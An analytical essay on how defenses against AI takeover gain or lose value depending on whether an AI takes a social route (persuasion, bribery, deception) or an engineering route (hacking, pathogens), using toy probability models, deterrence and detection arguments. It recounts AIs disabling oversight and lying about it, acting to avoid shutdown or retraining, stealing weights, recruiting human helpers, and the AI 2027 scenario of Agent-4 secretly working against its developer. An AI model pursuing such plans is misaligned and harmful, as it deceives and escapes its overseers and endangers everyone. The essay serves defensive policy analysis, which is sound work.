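# Societal and technical defenses against AI takeover: how the likely route changes their value

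## What are the social and engineering routes, and which defenses meet each?

In an AI takeover, one or more artificial intelligence systems gain control over humanity's future that humans cannot take back. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of this idea in the early decades of computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found that some experts consider such outcomes implausible, while others think even human extinction is possible. The report uses the term "loss of control" for any case where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

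Most takeover scenarios begin with a misaligned AI, meaning a system whose goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended. This conflict can arise by accident, because developers train modern AI systems without being able to fully predict what they will learn to pursue. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in that place.

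The concern is about systems that are far more capable than a coin-collecting agent and that make long plans. Whatever such a system's final goal, money, computing power and freedom from interference would usually help it succeed, and a shutdown would usually stop it. It could therefore seek power without valuing power for its own sake. Some laboratory evidence fits this pattern. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. The instruction invited that behavior, so the result is better evidence that models can act this way than that they would do so unprompted.

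### The two routes

Takeover scenarios divide roughly by whether people have to go along with them. On the social route, an AI gains power by persuading, deceiving, paying or threatening people, or because they hand it trust and authority. This can happen without violence or break-ins. For example, an AI adviser might serve a government well for several years, and ministers might give it a growing say over budgets, appointments and the armed forces. By the time they want the authority back, the officials who could return it owe their posts to the system.

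On the engineering route, an AI takes over using technology that it builds, seizes or breaks, with little need for people's agreement. For example, it might find a flaw in its developer's servers, copy itself to machines elsewhere, take over an automated laboratory and use it to make and release a pathogen, all without having to convince anyone of anything.

The distinction has a well-known ancestor in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work, and Bostrom asked which skills would matter most to one that set out to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists six, each with its uses:

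- intelligence amplification, for improving its own abilities;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and talking its way out of human control;
- hacking, for breaking out of human control and taking over other people's machines, funds and infrastructure;
- technology research, for inventing weapons, surveillance tools or spacecraft;
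- economic productivity, for earning what the takeover would cost.

Social manipulation belongs to the social route, hacking and technology research belong to the engineering route, and the remaining skills would serve either. Escape from human control appears twice in the list because an AI could persuade an engineer to give it network access or could gain access itself through a software flaw. Training the engineer to be suspicious would not prevent the AI from exploiting the flaw.

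Bostrom reserves the word "superpower" for a skill that substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. Since the skills are separate, a system could have a superpower in biology but weak social skills. That gap might not last. Bostrom also expected that a system strong in AI research could use that strength to build the social skills it lacked.

### Why the routes are ends of a scale

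Few plausible takeover plans would use only the social route or only the engineering route. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes a mixed plan in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. By "defeat" he means that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he expressly excludes subtle manipulation. Yet early in his scenario, the systems recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies rent servers and buy property in their own names, and because the property officially belongs to humans, the authorities have trouble detecting the danger. Under this cover, the systems earn money, develop weapons and arrange the manufacture of robots with hidden back doors.

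A single step can also combine the two routes. Hacking often begins with spear phishing, a fraudulent message tailored to its recipient, which works only if it fools someone, although a hacker who finds an unpatched flaw can get in without fooling anyone. A contractor who assembles laboratory equipment for an unseen client supplies technology, but the client had to use money and a cover story to get that help. A data center technician bribed to leave a machine unguarded may know exactly what is going on.

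Roughly, a step in a takeover plan is social if it would fail were everyone involved to refuse to help, and engineering if it would still succeed. Where a whole plan falls on the scale between the two depends on how many of its essential steps need help and how hard that help would be to replace.

### The defenses

Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, named three ways an AI could take over and a defense against each: cyber-defense against hacking computers, bio-defense against creating a plague, and "info-defense" against making people distrust each other. His essay *d/acc* (2025), whose title is short for defensive or decentralized acceleration, adds physical defense.

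A slightly different division between societal and technical defenses suits the two routes better. Societal defenses are institutions, epistemic security, financial identity checks and steps that require a human decision. Technical defenses limit what anyone can make, release, run or hack, regardless of whom the AI has persuaded. Most of these defenses predate the worry about AI takeover. Bengio and colleagues tabulated similar measures using non-AI precedents, and found little concrete evidence of how well most of the measures work in an AI context. The descriptions below therefore state what each defense is meant to do, which may differ from what it achieves.

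Institutions are the courts, legislatures, regulators, elections and oversight bodies that determine who holds authority and how they lose it. Governments run most of them, and the press and civil society monitor them. They are meant to stop an AI from turning influence into lasting power. For example, an AI that has won over a president still has to get past a legislature and a court.

Epistemic security is a society's ability to find out what is true and act on it despite deception and manipulation. News organizations, schools, scientists and online platforms all contribute to it, with no single body in charge. *d/acc* counts prediction markets and Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on X, among the useful tools. The aim is to stop an attack by preventing people from forming false beliefs.

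Regulators require banks and payment firms to verify who their customers are, a practice known as "know your customer". An AI has no passport, so these financial identity checks could hinder it when it tries to open an account or pay someone. Other services have similar checks. According to Bengio and colleagues, as of February 2026 models could not reliably pass the identity verification needed to rent cloud computing, a key step in copying themselves.

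A decision chokepoint is a step that cannot go ahead until one or more named humans approve it, such as the launch of a weapon or the release of a very large payment. The organization that owns the process, such as an army, a bank or an AI company, runs the chokepoint. It acts late in an attack, after an AI has proposed an action but before the action is carried out. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists requirements of this kind among the defenses against a gradual handover of important decisions to AI.

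Biosecurity covers measures against dangerous organisms, carried out by DNA manufacturers, laboratories and public health agencies. Some measures interrupt a pathogen's production, and others slow its spread after release. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin's reply to a published takeover scenario, recommends cleaner indoor air, fast quarantine and viral sequencing to slow the spread.

Compute controls restrict access to the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI systems. They include export rules for advanced chips and checks on who rents large amounts of cloud capacity. Governments set these controls, and chipmakers and cloud companies apply them. They are meant to stop an AI, or someone working for it, from acquiring the hardware to run more copies of itself or train a stronger successor.

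Software companies and security teams maintain secure software to defend against break-ins. Such software has fewer flaws for an intruder to exploit and limits what an intruder can reach. Protected infrastructure means power grids, water systems, communication networks and data centers that keep working under attack or recover quickly. Their operators divide networks into isolated segments and keep offline backups, so an AI that gets into one part cannot seize or disable the whole.

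| Defense | What it can block on the social route | What it can block on the engineering route | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Turning one leader's trust into permanent authority | Nothing directly, though they enforce technical rules | Social |
| Epistemic security | Winning belief or support by deception | Nothing directly, though it helps people recognize an attack | Social |
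| Financial identity checks | Paying recruits and bribing officials | Buying equipment under a false name | Mixed |
| Decision chokepoints | Acting on authority that no named person has approved | Launching or releasing whatever the step physically guards | Mixed |
| Biosecurity: DNA order checks | Posing as a legitimate customer | Obtaining dangerous genetic material | Mixed |
| Biosecurity: clean air, detection, stockpiles | Nothing directly | Spreading a pathogen | Engineering |
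| Compute controls | Renting chips through a front company | Running more copies or training a successor | Mixed |
| Secure software | Using a password that an employee gave away | Breaking in through a flaw | Mostly engineering |
| Protected infrastructure | Making threats against essential services | Disabling or seizing those services | Mostly engineering |

Some defenses are hard to assign to a single route, and checks on DNA orders are an example. Companies make synthetic DNA to order, and a careful company checks whether the requested sequence resembles that of a dangerous organism and whether the customer is who they claim to be. Bengio and colleagues put both checks in the same cell of their table, as ways of resisting a biological attack, but the two fail in different ways. If an AI has recruited a real biologist, the customer's papers are genuine and only the sequence check can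 stop the order. An AI that has designed a sequence unlike any on the company's list may pass the sequence check, but it still has to find a customer whom the company will accept.

### Hardening, alignment and restriction

Nearly every defense in the table is a form of hardening, which makes society and its infrastructure harder to attack without changing the AI. Alignment work tries to change what the AI pursues, so that it has no reason to attack. Restriction limits which systems exist, who can use them and what they can do, for example when a developer withholds a model or a government caps the size of training runs.

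Bernardi and colleagues similarly distinguish "capability-modifying" measures, which affect what AI systems developers build and how those systems spread, from "adaptation", which takes both as given and reduces the resulting harm. The equivalents in climate policy are cutting emissions and building flood walls. They divide adaptation into avoidance, defense and remedy. A company facing spear phishing can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details hard to find, defend against others by training staff to spot fraudulent messages, and remedy a successful theft by having planted false documents among the real ones.

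The argument for adaptation is that control over AI systems weakens as the technology gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of the price. More developers can then build a given system, and some will leave the safeguards off. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay on the same framework, cites cars as a precedent. Thanks to seatbelts, crumple zones and speed limits, road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because a misaligned AI, unlike a car, might search for gaps in the defenses.

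Compute controls can be restrictions or what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. A rule that keeps a company from training a dangerous model is a restriction, but the same rule fits avoidance when it keeps an escaped AI from renting chips, since it denies the AI a resource it needs for a harmful act.

Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could subvert top-down policing for its own use. Kokotajlo (2025), who helped write the scenario Buterin was criticizing, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because body armor for everyone is not feasible. He also argued that the world's most powerful AIs have to be aligned whatever else people do. But he agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, including bioweapons, if a friendly AI of comparable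 strength helped deploy the countermeasures quickly.

### The puzzle

If a society does decide to harden itself, the route to takeover seems to determine where it should spend its money. Good journalism, honest courts and well-briefed officials make people hard to fool. They look worthless against an attacker that doesn't need to fool anyone, such as one that releases a pathogen, because a pathogen infects the well informed and the gullible alike. Air filters look just as useless against an AI that people have willingly put in charge.

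A single plan can use the social route and then the engineering route. Kokotajlo worries about a case in which the US government and the company that built the first superintelligence both trust it while it deceives them. If it then releases a bioweapon, that step is engineering, and skepticism about the AI would not protect anyone from infection. Whether skepticism would have helped earlier depends on whether the AI could, without that trust, have obtained a laboratory to make the weapon.

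## How does the route change what a defense is worth?

The value of a defense depends on whether an AI has only one route available, social or engineering, can choose between the two, or needs both.

An example with invented numbers, which are not estimates of the real risk, shows how much the route matters. Suppose an attempt by the social route would succeed with probability *s* = 0.6, and an attempt by the engineering route with probability *e* = 0.5. Societal defenses cut *s* to 0.2, technical defenses cut *e* to 0.2, and neither kind of defense affects the other route.

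### Three ways the routes can combine

In a fixed-route model, the AI's circumstances determine which route it can take. An AI cut off from every network and laboratory might be able to act only by talking to people, while one that has escaped onto stolen servers might be unable to exploit anyone's trust. If the two cases are equally likely, the risk of takeover is the average of *s* and *e*.

In a free-choice model, both routes are open and the AI takes the easier one, so the risk is the larger of *s* and *e*.

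In a two-stage model, an AI's takeover plan needs a social stage and an engineering stage. For example, an AI might have to win over a laboratory's owners before it can make a pathogen there. Both stages have to succeed, so the risk is the chance that the social stage succeeds, *s*, times the chance that the engineering stage succeeds, *e*.

| Model | No defenses | Societal only | Technical only | Both |
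|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed route (average of *s* and *e*) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Free choice (larger of *s* and *e*) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Two stages (*s* times *e*) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The fixed-route model matches the common intuition that a society should spend its money on defending against the likelier route. Societal defenses lower the risk by 0.20 and technical defenses lower it by 0.15, whether or not the other kind is in place. If the engineering route were nine times as likely as the social one, societal defenses would lower the risk by only 0.04 and technical defenses by 0.27.

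That intuition fails if the AI can choose its route. Societal defenses alone then remove 0.10, because the AI switches to engineering. Technical defenses alone remove nothing, because the AI was going to use the social route anyway. Together they remove 0.40, four times the sum of their separate effects. A government that judged each program on its own results might therefore cancel both. Forecasts of the likely route are also of limited use here, because defending against that route can change which one the AI takes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a proposal by researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, to exploit the switch by closing technical routes so that an AI has to gamble on persuasion.

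In the two-stage model, either kind of defense works well alone, and adding the second removes little more risk in absolute terms. Technical defenses cut the risk by 60% with or without societal defenses, but once societal defenses have brought the risk down to 0.10, that cut amounts to only 0.06.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, recommend thinking in relative terms for this reason. In their analysis, a disaster causes extinction only if it gets past prevention, then response, then resilience, so the risk is the product of three probabilities. Halving any of them halves the risk, so the next dollar is best spent where a halving is cheapest. A probability close to 1 is usually expensive to halve. If a large asteroid strikes, for instance, little can keep the damage from becoming global, so they would rather fund asteroid deflection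 and secure food supplies. Each layer also gets more expensive to improve as the easy gains run out, so a large budget should cover all three layers, though a small one may be best spent on one.

This advice suits a two-stage plan. If people would trust almost any helpful system, *s* is close to 1 and the first money should probably go to blocking the engineering stage. But the advice can mislead when the AI can choose either route. Halving *e* from 0.5 to 0.25 achieves nothing while *s* is still 0.6, because the AI would already prefer the other route.

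### What a strong engineering route does to societal defenses

Skeptics of societal defenses argue that an AI that can hack networks and design pathogens doesn't need to fool anyone. Suppose they are right about its abilities, and *e* is 0.9.

With a free choice, the risk is then 0.9 whether or not there are societal defenses. The same is true for any *e* of 0.6 or more, so the skeptic doesn't need to assume an all-powerful AI. Conversely, if *s* were 0.9 because people were eager to put the AI in charge, technical defenses alone would be worthless.

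In the two-stage model, the same rise in *e* makes societal defenses more valuable. They now cut the risk by 0.36, from 0.54 to 0.18, compared with a cut of 0.20 before. The better the AI is at engineering, the more the risk depends on whether it can get the human help it needs first, and at *e* = 1 the social stage is the only obstacle left.

Evidence that AI systems are getting very good at biology or hacking therefore doesn't settle the dispute. It weakens the case for societal defenses if the AI can do without human help, but strengthens it if the AI needs that help. Even if the AI can choose freely between routes, societal defenses can be dismissed only while the engineering route stays open. If technical defenses cut *e* from 0.9 to 0.2, the risk falls to 0.6, and adding societal defenses then lowers it to 0.2.

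### Deterrence

So far the AI attempts a takeover whatever its chances of success. A more cautious AI might hold back. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at *L*, and carrying on peacefully at *B*. An attempt with success probability *p* is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which exceeds *B* only when *p* is greater than (*B* − *L*)/(1 − *L*).

If failure is worth 0 and peace is worth 0.25, the AI attempts takeover only when its chance of success is above 0.25. The risks then change as follows.

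| Model, with an AI that needs a chance above 0.25 | No defenses | Societal only | Technical only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed route | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Free choice | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Two stages | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A defense can now remove the whole risk without reducing the AI's chance of success to zero, as long as it pushes that chance below the threshold at which an attempt is worthwhile. In the two-stage model, either kind of defense is enough on its own. If the AI can choose freely between routes, both kinds are still needed, because one open route keeps an attempt worthwhile.

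If failure would harm the AI, it needs a higher chance of success before it will try. A partly successful attempt might expose the AI's other copies or lead its developer to retrain it. If failure is worth −0.5 to the AI, it will try only if its chance of success is above 0.5.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this choice more fully in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He compares the AI to an employee who has a 50% chance of getting away with stealing $10 million. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, but also on how much she likes her job, minds lying and fears the police. Carlsmith points out that these restraints weaken when takeover is easy and many methods would work, because fear of failure stops mattering and the AI can choose a method that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. Deterrence, like blocking, is therefore vulnerable to any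 route that society has neglected.

It also fails against an AI with nothing to lose. If peace and a failed takeover are both worth 0 to the AI, the threshold is 0 and even a tiny chance of success is worth taking. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, addresses this problem. A misaligned AI has little reason to hold back if it expects its developer to modify it or shut it down as soon as it pursues its own goals. The paper proposes paying AIs for their work and training them to value each extra dollar less the more they already have.

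In one of its examples, an AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay. If the AI valued resources in proportion to their quantity, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe, but a sufficiently risk-averse AI would cooperate for about $394. The risk-averse AI's choice depends on whether payment is more likely than victory, so a small change in the odds can reverse that decision. In the free-choice model, societal defenses alone cut the chance of success only from 0.6 to 0.5, but that would be enough to stop a risk-averse AI that put the chance of payment at 0.55.

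The weak point is training AIs to be risk-averse. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, co-author Elliott Thornley reported small experiments in which risk aversion learned on low stakes carried over to high stakes well but far from perfectly. The paper also says that payment would not restrain an AI that is nearly certain of winning.

People disagree about how much a misaligned AI would value peace. One commenter on an earlier Carlsmith essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, expected that an AI could get very rich through trade and law, and that the advantage of takeover over compromise might shrink even as takeover got easier. Another thought the peaceful options would be worth almost nothing to the AI, because its goals would hardly overlap with those of humans. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) accepts that the downsides of a takeover could outweigh the benefits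 for an AI, but doubts that this makes the danger acceptable. Experiments on current models can't settle what a far more capable system would want, so deterrence is better treated as a bonus than as the main reason to adopt a defense.

A threat also has to be believable. Gruetzemacher notes that the strongest responses to a rogue AI, such as cutting networks or power, could do catastrophic harm to people. An AI might reasonably doubt that any government would use them. The threat would be more credible from a country that could feed its population during a long blackout. On this argument, emergency food supplies might help deter an AI even though they block neither route.

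### Delay and detection

A deterred AI may wait for a better chance to take over. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a misaligned AI that weighs the risk of shutdown against the cost of confronting humans. As long as that cost is finite, the AI's best policy almost always involves removing the shutdown risk at some point. In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a critic similarly worried that cautious AIs might do nothing, or accept payment, until a takeover was more likely to succeed.

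The critic added that society would lose the evidence that a failed attempt provides. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a similar drawback of preventing accidents. In their scenario, a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city, so nobody bans more powerful systems, and a later one destroys humanity. But any one accident may do little to bring about a ban, so they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

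Thornley replied that hoping to catch failed attempts means accepting a real chance that one succeeds. With illustrative numbers, an AI would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 1%. Meanwhile, humans could pay cautious AIs to reveal their misalignment or do safety research. The critic still thought that a failed takeover would convince far more people than a paid confession, which seems right but is a poor reason to leave a route to takeover open.

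Waiting helps the AI only if its abilities improve faster than the defenses. In that case, *s* and *e* rise again, and the society has only postponed the attempt. But some AIs can't wait. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may have to act on poor odds or give up.

A defense can also slow down an attack that is under way. Suppose people have a 10% chance each month of discovering a plan. A six-month plan then has a 53% chance of going undetected, and a twelve-month plan has a 28% chance. A defense that stretches the plan from six months to twelve would nearly halve the risk, even if it blocked nothing. Obstacles that look weak because an AI could eventually get around them can therefore still be valuable. Having to recruit three people instead of one would slow the AI down, and any of the three might reveal the plan.

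Discovery is useful only if someone acts on it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend shortening the gap between detection and response, and ensuring the disaster can't disable the response. For example, officials shouldn't rely on computers to store their plans for a power cut. But Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than humans make decisions, in which case a monthly chance of discovery would be worth very little.

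### Defenses that fail together

The lowest figure in the first table, 0.04, assumes that the social and engineering stages succeed or fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much can depend on this assumption. If ten safety measures each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail at the same time, all ten fail together in 10% of cases, so they provide no more protection than one measure would.

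Dung and Mai compared seven ways of aligning AI systems against seven conditions that might defeat them. The easiest methods to apply, including training on human ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses. They concluded that research should often favor a less reliable method if it fails under different conditions from the rest. The same arithmetic applies to a bank's checks and a laboratory's checks, but we can't use Dung and Mai's ratings to estimate how often those would fail together, because the ratings are exploratory judgments about alignment methods.

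Societal and technical defenses can share a point of failure, even though persuasion and hacking exploit different weaknesses. For example, a country might use copies of one AI model to check news stories, screen DNA orders and watch for intruders. Carlsmith notes that copies of a model are likely to be aligned or misaligned together, and that this may partly extend to models that different companies trained in similar ways. A government under an AI's influence could also weaken both kinds of defense at once.

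Suppose there is a 10% chance that a single event disables all the defenses, returning *s* and *e* to 0.6 and 0.5. The risk with both defenses then rises from 0.04 to 0.066 in the two-stage model, an increase of about two-thirds, and from 0.20 to 0.24 in the free-choice model, an increase of one-fifth. The proportional increase is larger in the two-stage model because its low risk came from multiplying two small numbers, and a common failure undoes both reductions at once.

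Success in one stage can also make the next stage easier. Cappelen and colleagues account for this by estimating how likely each safeguard is to fail once the earlier ones have failed. They consider four safeguards: a technical limit on AI, a ban, alignment, and oversight. If each has a 50% chance of working after the previous ones fail, the chance of humanity's destruction is about 6%. That chance rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance of working, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. Moderate disagreements about individual safeguards can therefore lead to very large disagreements about the overall risk.

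For a two-stage takeover, *e* should be the chance that the engineering stage succeeds after the AI has already won people over. An AI that a government trusts may also have access to its laboratories and the cooperation of its safety inspectors. If that raised *e* from 0.2 to 0.4 despite the technical defenses, the risk with both defenses would double to 0.08.

### What the models leave out

Each of the three models allows the AI one attempt. An AI that could try one route and then the other, with independent chances and no penalty for failing, would succeed with probability 0.8 if there were no defenses. Societal defenses alone would reduce this to 0.6, technical defenses alone to 0.68, and both together to 0.36. Even a well-defended society would be in serious danger unless it caught the first attempt and shut the AI down.

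The models also assume that every defense is free and has no effect on the others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own analysis, noting that travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment. An AI might also misjudge *s* and *e* and choose the harder route, so a society could gain something by keeping details of its defenses secret.

The most serious omission is any attack that nobody has thought of. If the free-choice model includes a third route, with a 0.4 chance of success that neither kind of defense affects, the risk with both kinds in place rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and half of their benefit is lost. The effect is worse when the alternative is a two-stage plan. That plan has only a 0.30 chance of success even without defenses, so the AI takes the unknown route from the start and the defenses don't reduce the risk at all.

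Kokotajlo thought any particular attack could be foiled, but foiling all of them is harder. Gruetzemacher calls for an exhaustive list of the conditions that must hold for humans to regain control, such as power stations having physical shutdown switches that no software can override. He expects the list to require many experts and continual revision. It would expose known gaps, but nobody could be sure it was complete, which is a reason to spend some of the budget on defenses that don't depend on guessing the method of attack. These include noticing unexplained damage early and keeping food and power available while people work out the cause.

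## How strong is the case that an AI could take over without winning people over?

Whether the two-stage model fits depends on how much human help an AI would need to do anything drastic in the physical world, which in turn depends on how it would get hold of laboratories, factories and weapons.

### The bypass argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in "We'd Lose", chapter 6 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that a superintelligence would find a way around whatever obstacles people put in its way. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their comparison with a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry would meet weapons it had never imagined, and a superintelligence might likewise use science that humans haven't discovered. It could also think thousands of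 times faster than a person and copy itself in minutes.

Fast thinking doesn't make cells grow faster, so experiments could still hold the AI up. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in biochemistry the AI would need fewer experiments, because it would run advanced simulations and get more out of existing data than human scientists have. They also expect it to design its technology with enough margin to work even if some of its assumptions were wrong. It would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories and tools for the later ones.

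Over three chapters, the book tells the story of an AI called Sable. It steals its own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior), runs a copy that nobody monitors, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It does all this before it becomes a full superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves.

Kraus accepts that these techniques could speed up research a great deal, but doubts they would make self-replicating factories easy, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman. Simulation is also limited, because exact quantum calculations are feasible only for the smallest systems, and the usual approximations can have errors larger than the energy differences a chemist needs to predict. A design can tolerate such errors, and an AI could prepare several designs in the hope that one works, but we can't tell from this how many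 rounds of testing would remain.

Kraus also notes that Sable gets a lot of help from careless humans. Its developers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Tighter security might have kept Sable's weights inside the company, and tighter laboratory security might have prevented the pandemic.

In an earlier version of the argument, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker without knowing who the client is. So even this famous example of a bypass requires a company to fill the order and a person to mix the proteins, though neither has to trust an AI or know that one is involved.

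### Hired hands instead of nanotechnology

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming microscopic factories. He supposes that a misaligned superintelligence appears in a world much like today's and needs very little hardware, perhaps one chip to match one human mind. He thinks that within days or weeks it could earn or steal a fortune, break into nearly every computer system and spread copies of itself around the world. It could then get people to do what it wanted by hiring, bribing, persuading, threatening or tricking them. In his scenario, their main jobs would be to prevent anyone from building a rival superintelligence and to make and release new pandemic pathogens.

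This plan bypasses institutions, but it would fail if everyone refused to help, so much of it belongs to the social route. However, the help it needs is much easier to get. A government has to trust the AI before handing over its army, while a courier only has to want the fee for delivering a parcel, and if one courier refuses, the AI can ask another.

Each time an AI approaches someone for help, it also risks exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the people it approaches agree to help, 2% report it and the rest ignore it. If a single report ends the plan, the AI has a one in three chance of finding one recruit before anyone reports it, and about a 4% chance of finding three. A cover story that makes the work look ordinary could then matter more than charisma. If it cut reports to one person in a thousand while the same 1% still agreed, the chance of finding three recruits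 would rise to about 75%.

One of Byrnes's critics asked what would keep the AI running after the pandemic. Chips, robots and solar cells all depend on long supply chains, and the power grid would fail within days without people to maintain it. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies, leaving one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two remote-controlled robots. The robots scavenge more chips and panels from houses and data centers, and build more robots from spare parts. Solar panels can last 30 years and chips for decades, so the AI has plenty of time to work out how to manufacture replacements.

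The critic agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild, though painfully and slowly. The remaining dispute was over whether a very capable AI would run on so little hardware. If it needed a large data center, killing the people who kept the power on would also shut down the AI. It would then have to automate much of the economy before it attacked, which would give people a chance to notice. Byrnes's version is therefore strongest for an AI that is extremely capable and runs on very little hardware, but the first extremely capable systems may well need a lot of it.

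### Factories, supply lines and experiments

The broader objection is that building things takes years, however clever the builder. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten to build and fit out. Chip factories take years and cost billions of dollars. A novel weapon would require precision equipment, unusual materials, repeated testing and know-how that comes only from doing the work. A secret project would also have to hide all of this.

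Extra intelligence might not remove the delay. The number of scientific articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but scientific progress has not obviously sped up to match. This comparison is suggestive at best, since many of those articles may be of little value and the easier discoveries may have come first. But it counts against the assumption that a million more researchers would mean a million times more progress.

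*My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates two kinds of bottleneck that people who raise this objection tend to merge. Some, such as a shortage of chips, slow improvements in the AI itself, while others, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory, slow its effects on the economy. Smarter researchers can ease the first kind by using chips more efficiently, and algorithmic progress has accounted for about half of AI scaling since 2020. But using chips more efficiently doesn't speed up construction. A superintelligence could therefore arrive quickly and still be slow to change the physical world.

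Kokotajlo thinks even physical industry could change quickly. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined converting car factories to produce robots, much as governments converted civilian factories in wartime. Superintelligences in a data center would control the robots as they welded and assembled. Until there were enough robots, the superintelligences could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone.

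The possibility of converting car factories and directing workers by phone supports the claim that industry could expand quickly, but it does little to show that an AI could do without people. People own the factories, grant the permits and carry out the instructions they get by phone. The fastest way to build robots is to use the existing economy, and an AI can do that openly only if people let it. Building its own industry in secret would lose most of that speed.

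The objection is weaker against attacks that don't require industrial production. An AI could copy stolen software almost for free, and a pathogen replicates on its own after release. If there is an engineering route that needs almost no human help, it probably involves hacking, biology or both rather than a robot army.

### What would extinction take?

In 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, setting aside whether it would want to. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

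The team judged that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. It considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat, but a hard one to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens could kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

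The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons;
- the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without humans to support it.

The third requirement supports the two-stage model because it makes human help necessary even for attacks that seem purely technical. However, it is based on the team's analysis of three familiar threats, not a survey of everything a superintelligence might try.

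The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, objected that an AI has no reason to limit itself to those three methods. Its more important objection was that an AI can take control first and cause extinction later. The Netherlands had 9 million people in 1940 and surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 of them in Rotterdam, or roughly one in 8,000. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then kill everyone by any method, over any length of time.

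This is a strong objection to using the RAND result as reassurance about takeover. But the Rotterdam example also shows that a takeover by threat depends on how people respond. The Dutch surrendered because they thought further resistance was pointless, and a German army had already invaded. A takeover by threat requires fewer deaths than extinction but more obedience. Protected infrastructure and emergency supplies therefore also serve a social function, because a population that can withstand an attack has less reason to give in.

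### A takeover in stages

In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the scenario Kokotajlo helped write, an AI uses the social route first and the engineering route last. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its Agent-4 system is working against the company. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes to keep using the system. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4.

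| Date | What the AI gains | Whose cooperation it needs | Could they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Continued use of Agent-4 | The oversight committee, which votes 6–4 | Yes, if two members change their votes |
| November–December 2027 | More autonomy, and a role advising senior officials | The committee, the White House, Congress | Yes, because people can still switch it off |
| 2028 | A military role and a million new robots a month by year's end | Generals, regulators, investors, factory workers | In principle, but officials nearly always take its advice |
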